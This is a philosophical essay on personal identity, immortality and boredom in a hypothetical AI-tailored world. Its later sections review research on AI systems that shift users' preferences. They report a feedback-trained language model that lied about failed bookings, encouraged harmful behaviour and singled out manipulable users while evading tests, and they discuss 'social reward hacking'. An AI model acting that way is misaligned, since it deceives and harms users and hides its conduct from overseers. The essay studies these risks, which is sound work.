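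The succession is good evidence that a community can lead someone to believe he continues an earlier life, but much weaker evidence that he does. Weir cites a related point from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, that friends and family would also accept a replica they couldn't tell from the original. Bamford and Danaher themselves disagree. One thinks there is no truth about identity beyond what people believe, while the other suspects that this leaves something out.

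### Can a person grow into someone else?

In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2010), a blissful being from the future writes to a present-day human and hopes to be that person's future self. The being admits that the change would be profound, but says it could be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. Nobody thinks a baby dies by growing up, which suggests that an adult could also survive slow enhancement.

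The comparison works best on the biological approach, since the baby and the adult are one organism. It is less reassuring if identity depends on memories and intentions, because the adult remembers nothing of being a baby. A baby also has very little narrative identity to lose. Ines at thirty has a half-finished novel and an opinion of gardening, and she can reasonably mind losing them even if she remains the same person.

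Weir sets out a more exact version of the argument, by the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, surgeons replace one per cent of your brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. You surely survive, or else the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone noticing. The same reasoning applies to each further one per cent, so you survive the replacement of the whole brain. Chalmers adds that speeding up the process shouldn't matter, which would make instant uploading safe too.

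Weir answers that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would keep the brain working. But this difference supports Chalmers's argument only if a working brain is enough for the person to survive, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

Schneider uses the same series of operations to argue against the pattern theory. It seems to her that the fully silicon brain belongs to a replica, while the brain with one per cent replaced clearly belongs to the original person. Yet replacing a few more cells at any point in between could hardly turn the original person into a replica. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with the theory. A follower of Parfit would say that, as with the surgeon's switches, there is no answer to whether the person survives in the middle of the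 series. On either view, if Ines changes slowly, nobody can name the day on which she ended, but that doesn't prove she is still there.

Schneider suggests that pattern theorists could count a change as safe if it mimics the brain's natural way of changing. The living Ines does rather well by this test, because learning to like gardens over ten years is a fairly natural change. A memory chip or a new sense such as echolocation might fail it. Schneider's target is transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits. She imagines an enthusiast who starts with an internet connection in the retina and ends, centuries later, as a superintelligence. If any upgrade along the way removed an essential property, someone else would enjoy the results, and knowingly choosing that upgrade would be "tantamount to suicide". Her claim is conditional, because she doesn't say which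 properties are essential. She thinks transhumanists should answer that question before anyone follows their advice.

*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) reports Nicholas Agar's argument that radical enhancement, which improves important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, would change what a person values. Their old experiences and achievements would seem boring, so they would forget them more easily, and in effect the earlier self would die. Agar adds that people should judge this prospect by the values they have now, not by those they would acquire.

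Ines at eighty fits the description well. Fiction bores her and she knows her sister mainly from photographs, though nobody has enhanced her. So the danger Agar describes comes from the change in values, and enhancement is only one way to cause that change. But a person can be bored by her past without having ceased to exist. By DeGrazia's distinction, Agar has described a severe loss of narrative identity. It would also be a loss of numerical identity only on a theory that requires more shared content than the older Ines has kept.

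Brennan accepts Agar's worry and looks for a way round it, which he calls "non-radical radical enhancement". One generation takes a moderate enhancement, which becomes normal. The next generation adds another, and eventually people have abilities that would look radical to us. Brennan attaches three conditions:

- The effects of any new enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline.
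- That baseline is measured at the age of two or later.
- Some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood, so that nobody goes through a radical change from their baseline.

This may well avoid Agar's objection, but only because no single person goes through the whole change. It can't show that Ines could go through the same change in one life. If anything, the first condition counts against a long series of small steps, because it compares her with a fixed baseline, not with the woman she was yesterday.

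### Why Parfit thought identity doesn't matter

All of this assumes that Ines should care whether the gardener is her. Parfit argued against that assumption using fission, in which one person divides into two. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of one brain into a different body. Weir retells the argument with uploads, and here is that version with Ines in it.

Suppose technicians upload Ines to one computer, and a psychological theory is right that this is as good as ordinary survival. Now suppose they upload her to two computers instead. The two emulations can't both be Ines, because they are not identical to each other. Ines can't be just one of them either, because neither has a better claim than the other. So neither is Ines, and she no longer exists.

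Yet each emulation has the same relation to her as the single one had. Each remembers her sister and means to finish the novel. Parfit argued that if one such successor is as good as survival, adding a second can hardly make the result as bad as death. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which usually come with identity but can occur without it.

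David Lewis tried to show that identity and what matters in survival coincide. He proposed that two people had shared one body from the start and that both survive the upload. Parfit replied with a case in which someone later destroys the second computer. One of Lewis's two people then dies, although someone psychologically continuous with her is still alive on the first computer. Lewis conceded that wanting someone psychologically continuous with you to be alive is therefore still different from wanting to survive.

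Parfit's conclusion also changes what Ines should ask about the gardener. If connections are what matter and they come in degrees, her special concern for her future self can too. She might care a great deal about herself at thirty-five, little about the woman of eighty, and even less about anyone centuries later.

### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses Parfit's result against people who hope to become posthuman, meaning so enhanced that they are no longer clearly human by present standards. His argument has these steps:

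1. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is to escape death and enjoy a much better life oneself.
2. That is a good reason only if one's own future existence matters a great deal.
3. If identity consists only in psychological or physical continuities, then, as Parfit argued, it doesn't matter in that way.
4. So the wish makes sense only on the non-reductive view, that identity is a further fact.
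5. But the usual reason for thinking that a person could survive uploading is that identity consists only in such continuities.
6. The two views are incompatible, so the standard case for becoming posthuman is incoherent.

The living Ines can largely avoid Weir's argument. She doesn't need a reductive theory of identity to expect to wake up in her own body tomorrow, so she can believe that identity involves a further fact and still look forward to her tailored world. Weir aims the argument at people who would replace their nervous systems, and it applies fully to the emulated Ines.

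Most of his critics would attack the third step. Ernest Sosa compares Parfit to someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for six-sided solids with square faces. Once that person learns that these are the same thing, he should start to value the solids, not stop valuing cubes. Likewise, we should value continuity once we learn that identity consists in it. Weir answers with someone who prizes amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can sensibly think less of it. Which comparison fits depends on why people value survival. If Ines wants to live because she believes that she has an indivisible soul, she is like the owner of the amethyst. If she wants to finish her book and make up with her sister, learning that she has no such soul takes away much less of her reason to want to survive.

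That suggests the best reply is probably to give up the claim that survival matters and to value the continuities for their own sake. It may be enough that the emulated person remembers Ines's life, loves her sister and carries on with the novel, even if that person isn't Ines. Bostrom has hinted at this position, writing that people might be satisfied if parts of themselves flourished even though they no longer counted as the same person.

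Weir's first objection is that many people, himself included, would take little interest in a successor who wasn't really them. He would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. This is a fair report of how he feels, but it doesn't show that anyone who feels differently is confused. His second objection is that people who value the continuities should prefer changes that keep those continuities strong, which makes for a much tamer future than transhumanists promise. This works better as advice for designing a tailored world than as an objection to one. An AI that followed it would keep Ines's memories and projects going wherever it could. The gardener of eighty, who has only about 5 in 1,000 of the original links left, would be a poor result by the same standard that made uploading worth wanting.

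## Does a very long tailored life end in boredom or in someone else?

Ines has spent only fifty years in her tailored world so far. If an AI can keep her body healthy, or run her as an emulation, she could go on for centuries. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody has reason to want a life that never ends. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, tries out an elixir of life on her. She stays at the same bodily age for 300 years. By then everything bores her and leaves her cold, so she refuses the next dose and dies. (Williams gives her bodily age as forty-two, which was his own age when he delivered the lecture. The play puts her in her thirties.)

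### Williams's dilemma

Williams set two conditions for someone to reasonably want an endless life. That person must be the one who lives it, and the life must be suitably related to the aims that now make them want to survive. Numerical identity satisfies the first condition but not necessarily the second, because the old gardener could be Ines and still care about none of the things Ines wanted a future for.

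The aims he has in mind are what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to be alive. Ines's wish to finish her novel is one. Conditional desires, such as the desire for water, only tell her what she wants if she is going to be alive anyway. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in stages, which come to this:

1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has.
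2. So if she lives long enough, she will either become intolerably bored or acquire new categorical desires.
3. Neither prospect gives her a reason, now, to live beyond that point.

An endless supply of new things would not rule out boredom. Williams thought that everything that could make sense to a woman of Elina's character had already happened to her. Ines's AI could write her a fresh novel every morning, but if her character stayed fixed, she might eventually reach a point where no novel could interest her. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and no longer finds the unseen ones new in a way that engages her.

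Acquiring new desires would cure the boredom, but then the second condition becomes the problem. Pereira and Timmerman distinguish two readings of this problem. On the first, a person whose desires have all changed has literally ceased to exist. On the second, which they find more plausible, she still exists but is a "different person" only in the everyday sense, and her earlier self has no reason to look forward to her life. They support the second reading with a case from Jeff McMahan, in which you are twenty and will die within five years unless you take a cure. The cure would give you about sixty more happy years, but you would come to hate the sports you like, lose touch with your closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. They report no survey, and plenty of twenty-year-olds might well take the cure. But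 even hesitation would show that people want more from a future than extra happy years.

### Can an AI keep boredom away?

John Martin Fischer replies to the first half of the dilemma, the threat of boredom. He argues that some pleasures exhaust themselves, as one ascent of Everest may be enough for anybody, but that others are repeatable if they are well spaced. A favourite song soon becomes unbearable on a loop but may please for ever if played every few months. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) restates this reply and quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who said he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. An AI could space pleasures very well, since it would know when Ines last heard each song and how she responded.

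Lamont's example is weaker than it seems, because thirst is a standard case of a conditional desire, and a person can enjoy every glass of water without having any reason to be alive tomorrow. Music and good meals are better examples. Fischer imagines a comfortable life with some very pleasant experiences every week, forever, and claims that whoever lived it would have some reason to go on. He grants that this life lacks much of what people value, including love, achievement and helping others. If he is right, Ines would still have a reason not to die, but perhaps none of the reasons she had at thirty, such as finishing her novel, which she can do only once.

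Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add a second kind of project, aimed at something beyond the person's own experience, such as curing diseases or understanding physics. They see no reason why such projects would run out, because new diseases keep appearing and people keep writing novels. They suspect that Williams and Kagan picture life as a library with a fixed number of books. Their argument is convincing for the world we live in. In a universe of Ines's own, the AI would have to invent the diseases, and it could cure them all by changing a setting. She might still enjoy the research, but she would be doing it for the enjoyment, so it would be a project of the first kind. This would change if her research could help real patients outside that universe.

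Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish habitual boredom from situational boredom, which a particular situation produces, and draw on what psychologists know about how boredom forms. They conclude that Williams gives no persuasive argument that an immortal must be bored. They are discussing someone whose categorical desires never change, so their reply doesn't address the worry about changed desires. It also leaves open the possibility that most immortals would be bored. Gorman defends a version of Williams's view along these lines, on which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

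The bet is worse if Ines can't withdraw. If she can leave or die whenever she likes, she risks only some dull years. But Yampolskiy recommends that users forget their world is simulated, in which case she might not know she could leave.

Forgetting could also keep her interested. Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by one's twentieth *Hamlet* depends on remembering many of the other nineteen. Ordinary human memory might therefore protect an immortal from boredom without any help. Roy Perrett finds such a life "nauseating", because a person who keeps forgetting her progress towards a goal either never reaches it or has already reached it countless times. This objection is weaker against seeing *Hamlet* afresh every century, which sounds pleasant, than against writing the same novel every century, each time believing it to be the first. An AI could let Ines repeat the novel in this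 way by tactfully not mentioning the earlier versions.

### Outgrowing one's reasons to live

Other critics accept that an immortal's desires would change completely but deny that this would be a disaster. The cure in McMahan's case changes someone all at once, whereas the changes over a thousand years would overlap. Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that a person's projects need not all finish together, so old ones can overlap with new. Since the later projects will be hers, the person at thirty has reason to care about herself at a thousand. Pereira and Timmerman object, citing Marya Schechtman's earlier remark that a person can be robbed of her identity slowly as well as quickly. They add that watching oneself gradually turn into a political extremist, or someone obsessed with golf, might be more disturbing than a sudden switch.

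Both sides have a point. Chappell's overlapping projects give Ines a reason, at every stage of her life, to want the next stage. But they don't give her a reason at thirty to want the last one, unless reasons pass along the chain from each stage to the next. Schechtman's remark is a good ground for doubting that they do.

David Benatar objects that Williams's argument proves too much. Most children want nothing that they will care about as adults. *The (un)desirability of immortality* gives the example of a co-author who, as a child, wanted to be a professional footballer and would have found his future as a philosopher deeply weird. If a complete change of categorical desires removed all reason to go on living, small children would have no reason to grow up, which is absurd. This seems to me to refute the claim that Ines has *no* reason to survive if her desires will change completely. It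 leaves open the weaker claim that her reason may diminish as she shares fewer desires with her future self, so that at thirty she could sensibly give up her nine-hundredth year for something she wants now. That fits Parfit's suggestion that special concern for one's future self can come in degrees.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also question whether staying the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires. If it doesn't, an immortal whose desires change still meets Williams's first condition, and the argument depends entirely on the second.

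### Edelman's trilemma

In *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, the psychologist Shimon Edelman (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by way of memory. He describes a hike through a canyon in Utah, where every bend held a surprise. As he came back to his tent in the evening, it struck him that he could walk the loop again the next day, and he wondered whether he could go on enjoying such things indefinitely. He argues that humans, and any agents with a similar make-up, can have at most two of the following:

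- **Integral identity**: the whole accumulated record of one's experiences, apart from what people normally forget.
- **Situated happiness**: passing joy in novelty and discovery, as distinct from lasting satisfaction with one's life.
- **Effective immortality**: a life many times longer than the normal human span.

He derives this from six premises:

1. Forethought gives an agent an evolutionary advantage.
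2. In a complex or changing environment, a drive to seek novelty improves forethought.
3. Happiness evolved to regulate behaviour, including exploration.
4. It does this job only if it comes and goes.
5. Every memory has a finite capacity.
6. Accumulated experience makes up part of a person's identity.

The first four premises imply that an agent like Ines finds joy only in a continuing supply of new experiences. The fifth implies that new experiences must eventually push out old ones, and the sixth that losing the old ones disrupts her identity. If she refuses to lose them, she may be content but will have little joy.

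The first two premises explain where the drive for novelty came from. An AI that planned everything for Ines would remove her need for forethought, but she would still have inherited the drive. The third and fourth premises rest partly on computer simulations that Edelman ran with a colleague. In a foraging task, agents guided by a well-tuned mixture of momentary and longer-term happiness explored faster and did better than agents guided by results alone. Agents whose good moods faded too slowly were more likely to go extinct. This is some evidence about what natural selection favours in a forager, but much weaker evidence about what a person in no danger must feel.

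Edelman's argument has a gap after the fourth premise. People adapt to rewards, so a reward that is always available loses its value. It doesn't follow that only *new* rewards can restore the joy, because an old one might do so after a long enough break. Edelman might be delighted to walk the canyon again in ten years, for example. Fischer's reply to Williams depends on this possibility. Edelman says that reliving past pleasures soon loses its appeal, but his premises support this only for pleasures that come too often.

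The fifth premise is surely true of an unaided brain. Some people with highly superior autobiographical memory recall an enormous number of days in detail, so capacity might seem to be no obstacle. Edelman answers with a study of twenty such people, who scored higher than others of their age for "openness to absorbing and self-altering experiences". He reads this as a sign that their identities change faster. But a high score on a questionnaire about openness doesn't show that anyone's identity changed.

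An AI could perhaps give Ines a larger memory. Edelman warns that this might make her thinking less flexible, and that a digital store might never feel like her own memory. He also thinks that unlimited memory would defeat its purpose, because new experiences would eventually change her beyond recognition. That last claim is doubtful if we count links, as Parfit does. Suppose Ines has stored 1,000 episodes a year and lives another thousand years with nothing lost. The 30,000 episodes from her first thirty years will then be only about 3% of the total, but she will still have every one of them. Edelman's claim requires identity to depend on how large a share of the new self the old self makes up, while Parfit's counting favours the view that it depends on how much of the old self survives.

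### A memory that fills up

An illustrative calculation shows what the finite-memory premise would do to someone. Say that a memory holds 100,000 episodes and gains 1,000 a year. Nothing needs to go for the first 100 years, and then the memory is full. From that point each year's 1,000 new episodes replace 1,000 old ones, or 1% of the store, chosen at random. Of the 100,000 episodes present on the day it filled up, the number left after *t* years is

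100,000 × 0.99^t.

Half of what the person started with is gone after about 69 years, and over 99% after 500, even though she keeps 99% of what she has from each year to the next.

The result also depends on which memories the person loses. If the oldest always go first, the person keeps about the same amount of memory from year to year but remembers nothing from before a certain point.

| Years after the memory fills | Original episodes left (random loss) | Original episodes left (oldest lost first) |
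|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| 69 | about 50,000 | 31,000 |
| 100 | about 36,600 | 0 |
| 200 | about 13,400 | 0 |
| 500 | about 660 | 0 |

In both columns psychological continuity, the chain of overlapping links, never weakens. Connectedness, the direct links between two particular times, runs down to almost nothing in one column and to nothing at all in the other. (The example counts only memories. A person's character might last longer than her memories, or not as long.)

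The numbers also make Edelman's conclusion look less abrupt. On his definition, a person's identity stops being integral once she permanently loses a record, which here would happen in the hundred-and-first year, when 99% of the store is untouched. He exempts normal forgetting and has in mind the forcible deletion of memories central to someone's emotional life. But losing 1% of a full memory each year looks very much like normal forgetting. Whether the loss becomes serious depends on which episodes go, such as those that hold her sister's voice or the reason she began the novel. If the memory kept 10,000 chosen episodes permanently and replaced only the others, she would still have about 10,300 of the original 100,000 after 500 years, with just as much novelty.

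The speed of loss also depends on novelty. If Ines stored only 100 new episodes a year once her memory was full, she would take almost 700 years to lose half the original store. Repeatable pleasures might also help, since the four-hundredth hearing of a song may hardly need its own episode. So an AI could trade some novelty for longer-lasting memories, which is a much less stark choice than picking two out of integrity, happiness and longevity. Edelman himself allows that his conclusion may hold only to a degree, in proportion to how much of the three someone demands.

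### Methuselah

David Lewis used the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969, to ask what happens to a person under this sort of turnover. New memories crowd out Methuselah's old ones, and his opinions and ambitions fade too. Lewis supposed that connectedness ends after 137 years, an arbitrary figure chosen for definiteness. Any other figure would raise the same problem.

On the usual psychological theory, continuity is enough for identity, so Methuselah is one man for all 969 years, although at the end he has no direct connection to the boy he was. Lewis could not accept this, because he held that what matters in survival includes connectedness as well as continuity and, as his reply to Parfit's fission case shows, that what matters always goes along with identity. He therefore had to say that identity requires connectedness too.

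In *Survival and Identity*, Lewis treats a person as a series of stages over time, all of which must be suitably related to one another. Methuselah's stage at 300 can therefore belong to the same person as his stage at 200, or to the same person as his stage at 400, but no person includes the stages at both 200 and 400. The stage at 300 belongs to someone who began at 200, someone who began at 250, and countless others who began in between. They all share Methuselah's body at that moment, much as Lewis thought two people share a body before fission.

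Lewis's view implies that many persons are sitting in Methuselah's chair at once, which sounds absurd. He tried to soften this by counting stages instead of persons when we ask how many people are present, which gives the answer one. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) argues that this fails to rescue his view and that the view leads to further absurdities.

Lewis's view is strange, but it implies that nobody would live through a thousand years in a tailored world. The body might last the whole time, but no person in it would last longer than 137 years, so keeping the body alive longer would not extend anyone's life. On the usual theory, the same thousand years belong to one person who periodically loses touch with her past. Both theories accept the same facts about which memories Methuselah has and when he loses them, but they differ on whether a chain of strong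 links is enough to make one person, so studying him further could not decide between them.

Edelman's trilemma depends on a similar choice. He concedes that his argument is moot for anyone who settles for a "fluid and mutable" identity. If continuity is enough, the owner of the full memory can live for many centuries, go on discovering things and still count as herself. Edelman quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who thought only continuity was important to the self and expected people to care less about immortality once they recognised how much the self changes anyway. Edelman doesn't want a changeable identity for himself. He says he couldn't credibly claim to have been happy if he soon lost the memory of each experience. That is a fair objection for someone with severe amnesia, but it has less force in the random-loss example, where the memory of an episode lasts 100 years on average.

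### Peer's table legs

Unlike Methuselah, who changes because his memory fills up, Peer, an emulated man in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), changes because his software replaces his passions. Peer has an exoself, a program outside his simulated mind that can alter it, and at random intervals it gives him a new vocation. While he is making table legs, he can imagine nothing more satisfying than making more of them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy open their paper on AI-designed pursuits with lines from the novel about his earlier pursuits, which included over three hundred comic operas, most of them staged with puppets, and before that sixty-seven years studying the human brain. The quotation omits how Peer acquired these interests.

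Edelman cites the novel as an example of technology that could reset a person's drives. He had quoted Williams's remark that an immortal might be kept content by removing any awareness of other times and interests, and he thinks this would make the immortal something other than human. Peer's case is less drastic than the one Williams describes, because Peer still remembers the operas but no longer cares to write one. Methuselah loses both his memories and his ambitions, while Peer loses only his desires. A count of links that treated memories and desires as equal would give Peer a fairly good score, even though nothing that motivated him a century ago still does.

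Peer escapes boredom, but he seems to fail Williams's second condition, because a life spent making table legs has nothing to do with the aims of a man absorbed in the biochemistry of the brain. But Peer may always have had another aim, to be absorbed in something, no matter what. The exoself serves that aim perfectly, and someone who wanted nothing else from the future could coherently look forward to the table legs. Few people want only that. At thirty, Ines wants to finish *this* novel, and telling her that carpentry will thrill her just as much doesn't help her finish it.

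We also can't judge from Peer's contentment whether table legs are worth making, since the exoself would have made him just as happy with anything else. The exoself at least picks his pursuits at random, whereas an AI rated on Ines's contentment would have no reason to do that.

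## Does giving people what they prefer change what they prefer?

Peer's exoself changes what he wants by editing his mind. Ines's AI may not be able to do that, but it decides what she sees, hears and does all day, and people's tastes respond to their experiences. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an AI rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He and several colleagues later formalised the argument mathematically. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) covers the programs that choose what appears in a feed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AI systems in general.

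### Scoring a life when tastes change

The usual model of a decision-making AI has a world, a set of actions that change the world, and one fixed function that scores the results. The 2024 paper lets the scoring function change as well. At each step the person has certain preferences and the AI acts, and together these settle what the person prefers next:

next preferences = *f*(present preferences, the AI's action)

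In the full model, the state of the world matters too, and *f* gives probabilities instead of a definite result. "Preferences" here covers anything that affects how the person rates what happens, including beliefs and moods.

Once the scoring function can change, somebody has to decide which version of it counts. Write *r*(x, p) for the score that preferences p give to a year x. Then the AI could add up ten years of Ines's life in three ways:

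- By her initial preferences: *r*(x₁, p₁) + *r*(x₂, p₁) + … + *r*(x₁₀, p₁).
- By her final preferences: *r*(x₁, p₁₀) + *r*(x₂, p₁₀) + … + *r*(x₁₀, p₁₀).
- By the preferences she holds at each moment: *r*(x₁, p₁) + *r*(x₂, p₂) + … + *r*(x₁₀, p₁₀).

If her preferences never changed, the three sums would be equal. To see how much they can differ, suppose the AI is choosing between two plans for her first decade. The first plan suits the tastes she arrived with. She spends her mornings on the novel, which often goes badly, and rates each year 6 out of 10. Her tastes don't change, so the decade scores 60 by every method.

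In the second plan, the AI moves the charming gardener in next door. For two years Ines spends more time gardening than she would like, and rates each year 3. By the third year she loves it, and she rates each of the remaining eight years 9, because a virtual garden is much easier to get right than a novel. Her ratings add up to 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78. But by the tastes she arrived with, each of the ten years would rate only a 3, for a total of 30.

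| Preferences used for scoring | Serve her present tastes | Shift her tastes, then satisfy them | Plan the AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 60 | 30 | Serve |
| Final | 60 | 90 | Shift |
| Those held at each moment | 60 | 78 | Shift |

The total is 90 if the later Ines looks back on the two bad years as fondly as on the rest. If she scored those two years at zero, the total would fall to 72, and the AI would still pick the garden.

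If the gardener finds fiction so dull that she would give a year at the desk only a 2, she scores the decade in the garden at 90 and the decade at the desk at 20. The Ines who arrived scores the desk at 60 and the garden at 30, so the two women prefer different decades. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

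The total of 78 also makes sense only if the novelist's 6 and the gardener's 9 are on the same scale. Gardening may have made Ines rate more generously. If so, an AI that learned from her ratings would count the higher ratings as an improvement in her life.

### Why nobody has to intend it

The AI in this example compares 78 with 60 and picks the larger number, without having the goal of turning Ines into a gardener. A system that learns by trial and error can be simpler still. It treats many users in different ways and repeats whatever led to high totals. If changing people's tastes led to high totals, it will do more of what changed them, even if it has no internal representation of tastes.

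The AI's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over *n* years, serving Ines's present tastes scores 6*n*, and shifting them scores 6 + 9(*n* − 2), which is larger once *n* exceeds 4. An AI that planned three years ahead would leave her at the desk, but one that planned five years ahead would shift her tastes. Over fifty years, serving her present tastes scores 300 and shifting them scores 438.

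Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a person can have only two sets of preferences, and the AI can move them from the first to the second but not back. If the best long-run average score after the move is higher than the best without it, then an AI that scores each moment by current preferences will make the move, provided it plans far enough ahead. The gain eventually outweighs any points lost in the move, because the loss happens once and the gain continues. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates the first one, which scores -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. From the third step onwards, the total is higher than if the AI had not converted him.

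Stopping the AI from planning ahead works for Bob but fails with clickbait, which people click on today but which makes them trust the feed less tomorrow. A system that doesn't plan ahead serves clickbait every time, while one that looked further ahead would account for the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

Scoring everything by initial preferences isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him back. Optimising for initial preferences can even lead the AI to change them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that optimises for that ambition encourages him until he succeeds. He then finds that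 he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him. The same could happen with Ines's novel.

The paper compares eight objectives. Each one either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it often keeps the AI from doing anything. This is partly because the scores don't show which influence is objectionable. Bob's exact scores would also fit a man who dreads swimming, goes once under protest and loves it from then on. The model doesn't settle whether the change makes him better off, which is a question about well-being.

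Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. That comparison is reasonable for a chatbot, because the person could close the chat, but it is hard to apply to a tailored world. If Ines's AI did nothing, she would have no surroundings, and that would change her too.

### Simulated users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated feed. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started the users near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences lay in two other regions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The simulated users also drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, an assumption taken from a theory in economics.

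Over ten steps, a recommender that optimised only the next choice averaged 5.71 units of engagement per user. One trained for long-term engagement averaged 7.49, by moving users towards preferences that made them easier to predict. The first recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. When the results were scored by the preferences users started with, the order reversed, with 1.99 for the first recommender and −0.08 for the second. This is the same pattern as Ines's 78 and 30.

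Carroll and colleagues deliberately built in the predictable regions so that a long-sighted system could gain by shifting people's preferences, and they say that real settings may differ. Their result shows that ordinary training can find such an opportunity when one exists, but not how often real feeds offer one.

Language models can learn from feedback in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. The model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds it was doing the following:

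- It encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, if those users rewarded encouragement.
- It told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- It played down the dangers when users were wondering whether to try something harmful, because users who tried it and enjoyed it gave better ratings afterwards.
- It agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

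Only the third of these comes close to changing a preference. The false booking earned a good rating without giving the user what they wanted or changing what they wanted. Ines's AI could do the same by falsely telling her that her sister had called while she was asleep.

In a further test of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not detect the problem. All the users were language models, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from ratings of this kind, but not how many people give them. The 2% result still matters for a system with a single user, because a model that can tell from a few lines which approach will work on a stranger should judge this much better for someone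 it has observed for ten years.

### Preferences made together

So far, this report has treated preferences as something Ines has and the AI acts on. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that in a long relationship the user and the AI influence each other. The user shapes the AI through feedback and conversation. The AI shapes what the user wants and how they perceive what they get, so it changes both the preferences it is trying to satisfy and the user's judgement of whether it has satisfied them.

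They call one danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues such as flattery to shape a person's preferences and perceptions. This earns the AI short-term rewards, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither side intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against an outsider who is trying to manipulate them. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment, and they say researchers had given surprisingly little empirical attention to how AI changes preferences.

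*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that if people construct their preferences through interaction, the system helps to produce the signals it is supposed to optimise. The example above assumed that Ines arrived with a settled opinion of gardening. On many subjects, though, she would have no opinion until the AI offered her something, and the way it made the offer would influence the opinion she formed. Telling the AI to respect her initial preferences on those subjects would give it no guidance, because she would have none.

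Letting people design the AI themselves might help. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 169 people who had customised a chatbot, which asked why and how they did it. Many said that they and the AI had worked out its character together, and that this gave them more control. Some had asked it to push back against them. Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", an illusion of individual control over a powerful system. But they surveyed each person only once and didn't measure anyone's tastes before and after, so they could show that many people felt more in control, but not whether they were.

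### What feeds do to opinions

The clearest evidence that a real algorithm can shift what people care about comes from politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed used the platform more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not detectably change.

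Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, had little effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off, so part of the change persisted in their follow lists as well as in their minds. This may also explain an earlier null result. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that large experiments with Meta had found that switching off the algorithm barely affected political attitudes, but could not establish whether earlier exposure had already changed them.

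The experiment on X shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that it changed them by giving people what they preferred. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and comparing two feeds can't establish why it did so.

People's behaviour can also change lastingly without a change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a good cause. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggested that this was because the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. Similarly, if Ines spends more and more time in the garden, she may be growing fonder of it, or the AI may be getting better at making it appeal to the tastes she already has.

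Most research on recommenders measures what people consume, which makes it hard to tell whether their preferences have changed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment on podcast listening among about 900,000 Spotify subscribers in seventeen countries, and another on purchases from the furniture shop Wayfair. Such experiments can show that a recommender changes behaviour, but people may behave differently only because they are shown different things. The survey also covers attempts to nudge people towards genres they don't normally choose, and reports a residual change in users' profiles. That is closer to evidence of a changed taste, although a profile is still a record of choices.

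### Wanting more and liking less

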